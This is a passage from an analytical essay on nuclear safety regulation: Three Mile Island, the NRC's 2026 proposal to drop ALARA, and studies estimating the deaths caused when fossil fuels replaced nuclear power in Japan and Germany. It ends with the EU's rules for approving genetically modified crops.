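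Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps when they saw the water level rise in the pressurizer. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and that somebody shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power the core would quite possibly have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, separately described the danger of operator error in such an event. Nobody passed the warnings on to the companies that ran the plants.

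Both the manufacturer and the NRC had investigated the incident at Davis-Besse, so people could have known about the hazard. But the incident had no victims and no visible damage, and it was hard to explain to anyone who did not run a reactor. A hazard that anyone can picture, such as a huge pipe bursting, would have been easier to act on.

It is less certain that salience explains the regulators' mistake. Engineers ordinarily design for the worst case, and opponents of new plants had forced the hearings on emergency cooling by questioning whether the pumps would work. Hardware is also easier to test and license than human judgement. The Kemeny Commission documented that regulators studied large breaks and neglected small leaks, but it could not show that they did so because large breaks were easier to picture. The work on large breaks was still useful, because the containment, the thick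 building around the reactor, is designed to hold the steam from such a break, and it held at Three Mile Island.

A second misjudgement concerned hydrogen, a flammable gas produced when hot fuel cladding reacts with steam. When the NRC licensed the plant, it accepted the company's assurance that no significant amount would be in the containment until weeks after a large break. In the accident, enough hydrogen escaped within ten hours that it burned or exploded, raising the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch.

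Some hydrogen burned on the first day of the Three Mile Island accident, but the public became frightened of a separate bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor vessel. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that the bubble might become explosive, and headlines warned of a hydrogen explosion. Staff then worked out that the bubble, the most salient part of the accident, could never have exploded because the vessel held too little oxygen for the gas to burn. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, many of them before this finding and some on the governor's advice to pregnant women and families with small children.

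Very little radioactivity reached the area around the plant. Fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of many millions in the reactor. Walker and Wellock report that careful studies of the local population over two decades found no increase in cancer that could be attributed to the accident.

### Which reforms dealt with the causes

After March 1979, regulators had a real accident to learn from, and in one respect it was representative. On Rasmussen's figures, a minor fault compounded by human error was a far more likely cause of a core meltdown than a broken main pipe. Rules written in response to Three Mile Island therefore had a good chance of improving safety, as long as they addressed what had gone wrong there.

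After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators, and worked with the industry to promote simulators on which crews could practise handling accidents. It required power companies to reassess control rooms and their instruments, paid for studies of small breaks in reactor cooling pipes, and posted at least two of its own inspectors at each site. It also set up an office to collect and analyse reports from working plants, which was the obvious lesson of the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. The companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned.

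The new emergency planning requirements addressed a real failing in the days after the accident, when officials contradicted one another about whether people should leave. Better evacuation plans would not have kept the core covered with water, however, and the requirements also gave local governments a way to stop plants they disliked for other reasons. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the county refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the finished plant never went into commercial operation. A similar dispute delayed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for years.

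The reforms that treated all reactors alike were the least connected with the accident's causes. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the accident, resumed licensing for fuel loading and low-power tests in February 1980, and issued the next full-power licence that August. A short pause was reasonable while investigators established what had happened. But companies building reactors of every design had to wait, even though the stuck valve and the confusing water level mattered most for Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

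Timing made the changes more expensive. Over the following nine years the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors, most of which had received their construction permits in the mid-1970s, so builders had already poured much of the concrete when new requirements arrived. Moving a cable that would have cost almost nothing to move on a drawing now meant taking apart a finished wall. The company also pays interest while it waits. If it has borrowed $2 billion at 10%, a year's delay alone costs $200 million.

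The Kemeny Commission had warned that existing regulations were so voluminous and complex that they could harm safety, because companies put immense effort into compliance and came to equate it with safety. It wanted attention to people and organisations. The NRC responded with better training, but also with a long list of further requirements, the TMI Action Plan. An agency that has to show Congress and the public that it has learned something can point to new requirements more easily than to a change of attitude.

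Nuclear plants ran more smoothly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to several measures collected in Rust and Rothwell's *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (1995). Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from an average of 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. The average time between unplanned outages rose from 26 days before the accident to 53 days after it, and the plants with the worst records improved most. Most of the improvement came several years after the accident.

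These figures support the reforms but don't prove they worked. Operators were gaining experience and equipment was improving, so shutdowns would probably have become rarer anyway. Forced outages also lasted longer than before, so plants spent a larger share of their time in them despite having fewer. Companies may have been making more thorough repairs, or regulators may have been slower to let plants restart.

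Severe accidents at American nuclear plants are so rare that 20 years without one is almost worthless as evidence for or against any particular rule. In 1986 the NRC put the chance of a severe accident at an American plant in the next 20 years at 12%. If further reforms had halved that chance, the probability of avoiding one over that period would have risen only from 88% to 94%.

### Did the reaction make reactors unaffordable?

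Supporters of nuclear power often argue that fear led the United States to give up a cheap, clean source of electricity, and they can cite construction costs as evidence. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. Most of the American plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident ended up costing between about $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt of capacity, while plants finished before it had generally cost well under $3,000.

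This comparison exaggerates the effect of the accident, because sorting plants by completion date also sorts them by how well the work went. Suppose two companies started building plants in 1972. One finished in 1978, and the other, delayed by bad welds and poor managers, finished in 1984. The second plant counts as "after Three Mile Island" partly because it was already in trouble before the accident. Costs had also been rising among plants completed before the accident, from under $1,000 per kilowatt for those begun in the late 1960s to around $2,000 for those begun a few years later.

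*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), published 14 months before the accident, is the best evidence against blaming the accident for the industry's decline. It calls the industry's history a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story", and its figures show costs rising while orders collapsed.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Average reported cost of new plants, dollars per kilowatt |
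|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 217 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 240 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 329 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | 428 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | 560 |

The costs are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation explains only part of the rise. Reported costs rose by 158% in these four years, while general prices rose by 67% over the eight years from 1968 to 1976. Companies cancelled another eight reactors in 1977, and after 1978 they ordered no new ones for decades. The collapse was already plain by 1975, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot have caused it.

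Regulation may have raised the cost of nuclear plants even before Three Mile Island. Montgomery and Quirk concluded that costs rose before 1970 mainly because manufacturers, builders and licensing staff had more work than they could handle. After 1970, in their view, the main causes were stricter safety standards and changes in licensing that opponents of the plants had brought about, including environmental and antitrust reviews. Some utilities also postponed plants because demand for electricity had weakened or they could not raise the money. Montgomery and Quirk considered the data too poor for a statistical test, so they relied on a historical account. If they are right, critics of regulation have a stronger case against the rules of the early 1970s than against the reaction to Three Mile Island, and some of those rules, such as the antitrust reviews, had nothing to do with accidents.

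The early prices were also misleading. Between 1962 and 1966, reactor manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed prices to win customers. General Electric offered the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, which made it cheaper than coal there. Manufacturers generally spent far more on these plants than the utilities paid them. Part of the later increase over 1960s prices therefore reflects the end of below-cost pricing.

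The energy analyst Mark Cooper, a critic of new reactors, uses the same history to defend regulation. He argues that companies ordered large reactors before engineers had settled how to make them safe, and that later rules made the companies pay for safety that the first prices had left out. Browns Ferry and Davis-Besse support his account. But a rule can address a real defect and still cost more than it is worth. To answer that objection, Cooper would need estimates of how much risk each rule removed, which hardly anyone has produced.

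Rust and Rothwell measured how the accident changed the value of existing plants. They treated the accident as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions suddenly enough for researchers to compare behaviour before and after. They used monthly records for 1975–1979 and 1984–1993 and left out the years between, when companies were still installing equipment and did not know what regulators would ask for next.

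Rust and Rothwell inferred profits from operators' decisions. Each month an operator can run a reactor, stop it for maintenance or refuelling, or close it for good. An operator who stops more readily at a sign of trouble must expect to lose more by carrying on. They modelled an operator who chooses whatever brings the largest long-run profit, then worked out what profits would explain the recorded choices. They concluded that existing plants had lost over 90% of the profit they could expect from continuing to operate. The model also correctly predicted that companies would lengthen the time between refuellings from 12 months to 18.

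Changes other than the accident may also help explain this result. State commissions that set electricity prices had become less willing to let companies pass rising costs on to customers, and fossil fuels became cheaper. All American reactors faced the new rules, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The study also leaves out the cost of building plants. In 1990 the median nuclear plant was still cheaper to run than the median coal plant, at 1.81 cents per kilowatt-hour against 2.25. With construction included, the nuclear plant cost 4.69 cents per kilowatt-hour and the coal plant 2.76.

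A loss of profit also differs from a loss to society. The law limits how much a plant's owner must pay after a disaster, so some of the profit before 1979 may have come from putting other people at risk. Rust and Rothwell acknowledge this and do not try to judge whether regulators gave safety too little weight before the accident or too much after it.

The reaction to Three Mile Island probably made many half-built plants much more expensive than they needed to be, and it sharply reduced the value of finished ones. The decline in orders had already begun, but the reaction may have made it permanent. Montgomery and Quirk thought in 1978 that the decline might be only a pause, since orders had always come in cycles. Besides the price, a company deciding whether to order a reactor in the 1980s had to consider unpredictable requirements and a hostile public, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986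 made both worse. Nobody can say how many plants companies would otherwise have ordered, so it is hard to estimate the harm done by the fuels they burned instead.

Experience abroad shows that the American rise in costs was not inevitable. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found much milder increases in several countries, and falling costs in some periods. Those countries had different regulators, but they also differed from the United States in how many companies built reactors and how often they repeated a design, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

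### No safe dose

The rules on everyday radiation have a different origin. They cover the small doses that workers and people living near plants receive during normal operation, and they rest on the linear no-threshold model. According to this model, every dose, however small, adds to a person's risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

The unit of dose used here is the rem, or for small doses the millirem, a thousandth of a rem. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. The NRC's figures imply that one rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's risk of dying of cancer. Someone who received 25 millirem a year for 70 years would accumulate 1.75 rem, and the added risk would be

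1.75 × 0.0005 = 0.0009,

or about 9 in 10,000.

Researchers cannot observe an effect that small. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so a study would have to distinguish 20% from 20.09%. By a statistical calculation, it would need about three million exposed people and as many unexposed people to have a good chance of finding the difference. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups could hide the effect. The model therefore extrapolates to low doses from the effects scientists have observed at higher ones, for instance among atomic bomb survivors. Its critics reply that cells can repair slight damage, so the true risk at low doses may be smaller than the model predicts, or zero.

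If no dose of radiation is completely safe, it makes sense to keep doses below the legal maximum where this is cheap. US regulators adopted this principle, called "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), in 1971, eight years before Three Mile Island. A plant that complied with the dose limits could still break the rules if it had ignored an easy way to reduce exposure.

The word "reasonably" is supposed to make cost a consideration. The NRC has a benchmark of $5,200 for avoiding one person-rem, which is one rem received by one person. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that comes to about $10 million per death prevented, a fairly ordinary value in American regulation. The NRC now says that companies' own benchmarks vary widely and are generally significantly higher. If so, companies are paying more to prevent a death from radiation than the agency thinks worthwhile. Some precautions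 may also do net harm. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives the example of a worker who puts on a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a low dose. The worker moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress worse than the radiation.

### The attempt to drop the rule

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order aimed to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It asserted that the linear model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and directed the agency to reconsider both.

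In July 2026, the NRC kept the linear model but proposed to drop ALARA. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the NRC considers the linear model the most appropriate basis for radiation protection and finds no alternative ready for use. It proposed removing ALARA because inspectors and companies had come to read it as "as low as possible". In 2021, the NRC had refused petitions to remove ALARA, explaining that the rule required only reasonable measures. It still interprets the rule that way, but now says that nobody can tell when a company has done enough.

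The NRC proposes to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which duties begin at set doses. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem in a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. Below the annual limit of 5 rem, employers could decline a further precaution by showing that it cost too much. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged" when the NRC (2026) announced the plan.

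The NRC's proposal would keep the basic limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 100 millirem for the public, but it would loosen others. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) explains that a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the average over five years stayed below it. The NRC would also raise its limit on doses from a plant's radioactive emissions from 10 millirem a year to 25. It estimates that this would raise the added lifetime risk of fatal cancer from 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 for someone who received the full amount. Real doses would be much lower, because the estimate assumes a person living at the plant's boundary.

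The objections reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) come from people with quite different views of nuclear power. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, says that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, favours more clarity but had expected the agency to define "reasonable" and keep the rule. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the NRC considered this but decided that a clarification would probably not settle the argument.

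Higley is concerned that without ALARA, the dose limits would have to work alone, which they were never meant to do. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year for workers, and the American limit is 5. The NRC once decided against adopting the lower figure, partly because workers were already receiving less than that with ALARA in place. Dropping the rule would therefore remove one of the agency's reasons for keeping the higher limit.

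The industry responds that doses will stay low because high-radiation work is slow and expensive, with restricted access and extra surveys. That is plausible for large plants with established routines, but less reassuring for new companies with new designs, the companies Nieh expects to benefit most.

If anything, newer evidence on low doses counts against the executive order. Two very large, ongoing studies of radiation workers, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises in a straight line with dose, even at low levels. Amir Bahadori, a radiation specialist at Kansas State University who thinks people have consistently misread ALARA, told Nuclear News that the NRC had failed to acknowledge important studies supporting the linear model. He added that very low emission limits make it easy to rebut claims that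 nuclear plants harm their neighbours, and warned that looser limits would make this harder.

The financial case is weak too, at least for existing plants. The NRC estimates that the changes would save the industry $9.53 million a year. American reactors produce roughly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even if power plants received all of the saving, it would be about a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Either ALARA was never a large part of the cost of nuclear power, or most of the benefit would come from new reactors, which the estimate may not include. Companies could also keep their existing programmes, which would reduce both the saving and the danger.

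The NRC took comments until 31 August 2026 and expected to finish the rule within months. It had apparently not done so by early December, although the order's 18-month deadline had passed in November. It had completed other parts of the programme, including a rule issued in October that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the order.

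The NRC is also narrowing the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes deregulation, describes a rule published on 17 November that will take effect in February 2027 unless serious objections force the NRC to withdraw it. Under the rule, the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, will need the NRC's approval to start general reviews of its own, and will confine itself to safety questions that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

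Before 1979, a stuck valve would hardly have counted as novel. The committee had received the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's analysis of the problem more than a year before Three Mile Island, but the warning did not reach the operators. A wide remit therefore did not guarantee that the committee would act on an undramatic hazard. Under a narrower remit, it may have less reason to look for such hazards.

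## What replaced nuclear power, and at what cost

A country that closes its reactors still needs electricity. Power companies can burn more coal or gas, build wind farms or import power, and customers facing higher bills can use less. Any of these responses may also cause harm, which is the substitute risk of closing the reactors. The net benefit of a restriction is the harm it prevents minus the harm caused by whatever people use instead.

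Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) estimates the deaths each source of electricity causes through accidents and air pollution, excluding climate change. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The last column multiplies the death rates by 50 TWh, roughly the nuclear output Germany lost each year after 2011.

| Source | Deaths per TWh | Deaths from 50 TWh |
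|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 1,250 |
| Oil | 18 | 900 |
| Gas | 3 | 150 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | 65 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 2 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 1 |

The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. The Chernobyl toll is disputed, and some estimates from the early 2000s were as high as 60,000. Using 60,000 would raise the nuclear rate to roughly 0.7 deaths per TWh, still well below the rate for gas. The coal figure comes from European plants with good pollution controls, and the worldwide rate may be four to nine times higher, according to Our World in Data.

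Whether closing a reactor saves lives depends almost entirely on what replaces it. Wind farms would change the number of deaths too little to measure, but coal plants would kill many people, far more than the reactor would be expected to kill.

Deaths from coal smoke are easier to overlook than a nuclear accident, which happens at a known time and place and has a known operator. Coal smoke worsens common illnesses such as heart disease, so researchers can estimate how many people it kills but cannot say who they are. The economist Olivier Deschenes makes a similar point about Germany in *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), writing that nuclear risks are visible and salient, while deaths from air pollution are hard to attribute to particular power plants.

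The lack of named victims cannot be the whole explanation, because the cancer deaths that researchers project from Fukushima are statistical too. People pay attention to those deaths anyway, probably because they can trace them to an event they remember.

### Colder homes in Japan

Japan had 54 reactors when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies restarted old fossil-fuel plants and imported more fuel, and household electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) investigated whether people died because they heated their homes less.

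Japan's electricity regulations made the effects of higher prices easier to study. Each of ten regions had a single power company, which needed a ministry's permission to raise household prices. Prices therefore rose at different times and by different amounts, depending on how much nuclear power a region had lost and which fuel replaced it. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had relied on reactors for 28% of its electricity, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors.

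Neidell and colleagues used monthly records from 21 large cities for 2007–2014. They connected prices to deaths in three steps:

1. Households used about 3% less electricity two months after a 10% price increase. The response was clear in winter but too uncertain to establish in summer.
2. Each additional day below freezing raised the death rate for the month by about 0.7%, compared with a day at 15–19°C.
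3. Freezing weather killed more people when electricity cost more. A 10% price increase added about a third to its effect.

Higher prices were linked to more deaths from heart and circulatory disease, which cold aggravates, but not to more deaths in mild weather. Both patterns make it more likely that the higher prices caused the deaths.

The researchers attribute 1,683 deaths a year in these cities to freezing weather between 2011 and 2014, and 320 of those to the price increases. Over four years that comes to 320 × 4 = 1,280. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure is

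1,280 / 0.28 = 4,571,

which they report as over 4,500.

This scaling assumes that people elsewhere had the same weather as those in the sampled cities and responded to cold and prices in the same way. The weather assumption is a problem because winters vary so much across Japan. Sapporo, the only sampled city on the northern island of Hokkaido, has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, while the cities around Tokyo average 43. Sapporo has only about 5% of the people in the sample but, on these figures, accounts for some 60% of their exposure to freezing weather. Much of the estimate therefore depends on one city, in a region where kerosene and gas heaters are more common. The price effect persisted when the researchers excluded the northern cities, but this does not show how many people died. The rest of Japan includes colder towns than Sapporo and southern ones that rarely freeze, so the national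 figure could be too high or too low.

The calculation also attributes the whole price increase to the shutdown. Oil rose above $100 a barrel in 2012, and prices went up 14% even in Okinawa. If prices in Hokkaido would have risen that much anyway, the shutdown caused only 19 percentage points of the 33% increase there, and the estimated deaths in Hokkaido would fall by about two-fifths. On the other hand, the study leaves out deaths from pollution caused by burning more fossil fuel.

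Neidell and colleagues compare their result with a projection that radiation from Fukushima will eventually kill 130 people. They also cite 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation, for a total of 1,362. That is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths they attribute to price increases in the 21 cities, so only the national extrapolation shows more deaths from the price increases than from the accident. The evacuation deaths are also a substitute harm, because the evacuation was meant to protect people from radiation.

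A shorter account of the research, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2020), concludes that ending nuclear production probably did more harm than good. The comparison with Fukushima cannot establish this, because that accident had already happened and closing the other reactors could only prevent future ones.

Japan had 37 reactors in operation in March 2011, so stopping them for four years avoided at most about 150 reactor-years of operation. The highest of Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's estimates after Fukushima was 1,950 core melts per million reactor-years, which implies 0.29 accidents in that time. If each accident killed 1,362 people, the shutdown prevented roughly 400 expected deaths. Even on the smaller estimate of 1,280 deaths, then, the shutdown killed more people than it saved, unless the next accident would have been more than three times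 as deadly as Fukushima, as one upwind of Tokyo might have been. Japan also had good reason to stop its reactors for long enough to check their defences against earthquakes and tsunamis, and the study does not estimate how long a pause would have been worthwhile.

### More coal in Germany

Germany had 17 reactors in early 2011. A previous government had planned to close them all by about 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had recently put off the last closures until the 2030s. After Fukushima, her government returned to the 2022 deadline and closed eight reactors immediately. Because the economics of German reactors had not changed, the effects of the decision are easier to separate from its causes.

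Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated those effects from hourly records of power plants. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits. They then used the model to compare plants' output in the years to 2019 under two scenarios, one with the reactors closed and one with them still running.

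Jarvis and colleagues used a model to estimate that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because burning more fossil fuel increased people's risk of dying from air pollution.

An earlier working paper by the same authors, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), covers a shorter period in more detail. Germany lost about 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 TWh of the replacement, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The added pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year. The working paper put the total cost at $12 billion a year, or $6.4 billion with a life valued at $3 million instead of $7.9 million. The published range has since replaced the $12 billion figure.

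Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a nuclear accident would have to be for the phase-out to be worth its cost. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, the last one in 2032, and that an accident on the scale of Fukushima would cost $750 billion. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the phase-out would break even only if such an accident had a 33% chance of happening in Germany over that period. Repeating the calculation with the published costs gives a chance of roughly 10% to 25%.

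The historical record implies a much lower probability. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents of that size, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Running 17 German reactors for ten more years would have added 170 reactor-years, which at the worldwide rate implies about a 2% chance of such an accident. People often pay more than their expected loss for insurance, so a very cautious government might still have chosen the phase-out. But the phase-out caused losses at least four times as large as the expected loss from an accident, and most of those losses were other people's deaths.

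In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes notes that Germany's anti-nuclear movement dates from the 1970s and that many people remembered the fear after Chernobyl, so Fukushima alone does not explain this support. The debate did cover some of the harms of replacing nuclear power. Stephen Jarvis told Grist, in *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, that it had mostly concerned electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution a secondary issue.

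According to the working paper, the phase-out raised annual operating profits by 17% at lignite plants and 64% at hard coal plants. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, which probably made them less determined to fight the closures.

### Lobbying after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading radioactive material across much of Europe. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) argue in a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, that coal, oil and gas interests used the resulting fear to hold back a competitor.

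They found that after Chernobyl, American fossil-fuel companies became about four percentage points more likely, relative to other companies, to donate to political campaigns in an election cycle. Those that donated did not clearly give more. Members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a link that had not existed before the accident and was strongest in close votes. This does not prove that the money changed votes, because companies may have chosen to support members who were already turning against nuclear power.

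Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before Chernobyl printed more anti-nuclear articles in the months after it, although fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising. Editors may have wanted to please their advertisers, but their newspapers may also have had readers who worked in the oil and coal industries.

In Britain, miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, each of these members made about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months than otherwise expected. They did not talk more about hospitals or health in general, and members sponsored by other unions showed no similar increase. Most of the change came from 1987 onwards, not in the first months of alarm. The miners had just lost a long strike against a government that wanted nuclear power partly to reduce its dependence on them, so they had their own strong motive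 to oppose nuclear plants.

This is some of the better evidence that availability entrepreneurs, in Kuran and Sunstein's sense, take advantage of an accident, because it compares the same people and newspapers before and after. It does not show how many reactors the lobbying stopped. In Britain a central board made most nuclear decisions, and Parliament rarely voted on them. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reports that construction slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. That fits the lobbying explanation, but those countries also had more of their own fuel to burn instead.

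### Counting reactors nobody built

Makarin and colleagues also estimate what the slowdown cost. In the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, the number of operating reactors grew more slowly after Chernobyl, by 0.301 reactors per country per year. Over 38 years that makes

0.301 × 34 × 38 = 389 missing reactors.

They then used satellite measurements from 2001 onwards to estimate how much the air in the nearest city improved after a nuclear plant opened. They estimated that this cleaner air added an average of 816,058 life-years per plant. Multiplying this by 389 gives their estimate of 318 million lost life-years, including 141 million in the United States.

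The authors warn that this number "should not be interpreted literally". The pollution data start 15 years after Chernobyl, when a new plant may have displaced a different amount of fossil fuel than a new plant in the 1980s. They also could not count the benefit of avoided meltdowns, so they do not claim that the world would have been better off overall with more reactors.

The arithmetic has other problems. The 389 are reactors, but the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have several. If each plant had two reactors, the total would fall by half. The calculation also counts the same benefit for a reactor that would have opened in 2020 as for one that would have opened in 1990, though the earlier one would have had 30 more years to displace coal. The total could also be too low, because 0.301 is the smallest of the paper's estimates of the worldwide slowdown, and the others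 are about twice as large.

The slowdown may also have made the remaining reactors more dangerous, because companies had no new plants to replace the old ones and kept them running longer. Makarin and colleagues find that the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older than it would have been if democracies had followed the same path as other countries, and that older reactors have more accidents. Rules that make new plants hard to build can therefore raise the risk of accidents by keeping older plants in use.

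### What would have happened otherwise

Each of these studies compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and the estimate is more reliable for a reactor that closed than for one that was never built. When a running reactor closes, other plants have to replace its output the same day, and hourly records show which ones do. Estimating the effect of not building a reactor requires assumptions about decades of orders, fuel prices and politics.

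Even the German results depend partly on such assumptions. After Fukushima, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%, so it might have built fewer wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year. The share of coal makes more difference. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group, estimates that the phase-out has led to 24,000 premature deaths, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023. That is about 30 deaths per TWh, compared with 21 in the working paper, where coal replaced only about two-thirds. This difference in coal use is enough to explain nearly all of the gap.

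Estimates that start from an earlier date are more contentious. The researcher Jan Emblemsvåg calculated that Germany could have spent about €600 billion less on its energy transition by keeping its reactors and not speeding up renewables. Fraunhofer ISI's *Critical response to the scientific article "What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?"* calls the analysis scientifically untenable. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse for society than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term. He is right when a government is deciding whether to build a reactor, because construction costs matter and the reactor may be competing with wind and solar power by the time it opens. Construction costs matter much less when a government is deciding whether to close a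 working reactor.

American estimates differ widely in such assumptions. Makarin and colleagues describe Three Mile Island as a relatively small accident and point out that the number of American reactors kept rising after it. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, blame Three Mile Island for stalling nuclear power's growth and estimate that 2.3 million premature deaths could have been avoided if that growth had continued. If each of those people lost ten years of life, the total would be 23 million life-years, about a sixth of the 141 million that Makarin and colleagues estimate the United States lost because of Chernobyl's effect on nuclear power.

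American reactor orders collapsed before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which weakens both estimates. The number of reactors in operation rose during the 1980s because builders were finishing old orders, and it would have levelled off afterward even without Chernobyl. Extending the earlier trend therefore counts many reactors that no company planned to build. The goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which Poberejsky and Gex cite, was already out of reach before Three Mile Island.

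A simpler calculation considers only reactors that existed. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council estimated that if coal plants had replaced all 104 American reactors in 2005, the additional air pollution would have caused thousands of premature deaths a year.

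## Genetically modified crops and Europe's precautionary rules

Genetically modified crops have never caused a disaster comparable to the accidents that nuclear regulators reacted to, and nobody has shown that eating an approved crop makes people ill. Yet the European Union (EU) regulates them more strictly than almost any other food.

European law defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) by how it was made. Under Directive 2001/18, the main EU law on releasing such organisms, an organism counts as modified if people have altered its genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Lawyers call this process-based regulation. Trait-based regulation depends instead on the new plant's characteristics, such as whether it contains a toxin, spreads into the wild or survives weedkiller.

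Suppose two breeders want oilseed rape that survives a particular weedkiller. The first soaks seeds in a chemical that causes random mutations, sprays the seedlings and keeps the survivors. The second makes the same mutation with gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place. Farmers would spray both crops in the same way, and weeds could become resistant in both fields. But the EU's GMO directive exempts older ways of causing mutations, so only the second plant needs approval as a GMO. Canada regulates by trait and would assess either plant if the tolerance was new to the species there.

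A rule based on how a plant was made is easier to apply than one based on its traits, because developers know which method they used, whereas officials may disagree about whether a trait is new enough to matter. When European governments adopted the first directive of this kind in 1990, scientists had little experience of modified crops, so it was reasonable to treat genetic modification as a warning sign. But the method is a poor guide to risk if plants made by older methods carry the same hazards, or if modified plants turn out to be no more dangerous.

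Moving a gene from one species to another is also easy for non-experts to picture, and opponents' talk of "frankenfoods" made it easier. But the controversies that made these crops notorious came after 1990, so they cannot explain why the EU regulates crops by the method used to make them, though they may explain why it applied the rules so strictly.

### How a modified crop gets approved

Most applications follow a 2003 regulation on modified food and feed.

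1. The developer submits a dossier on the inserted DNA, the plant's composition, and any toxic, allergic or environmental effects. It must also supply a test that detects the plant.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, assesses the dossier. It has six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more data.
3. EFSA publishes its opinion, and the public has 30 days to comment.
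4. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision within three months. It may depart from EFSA's advice if it explains why.
5. National governments vote. A decision either way needs 55% of the countries, with 65% of the population. If they reach neither, an appeal committee votes, and if that also fails, the Commission decides.
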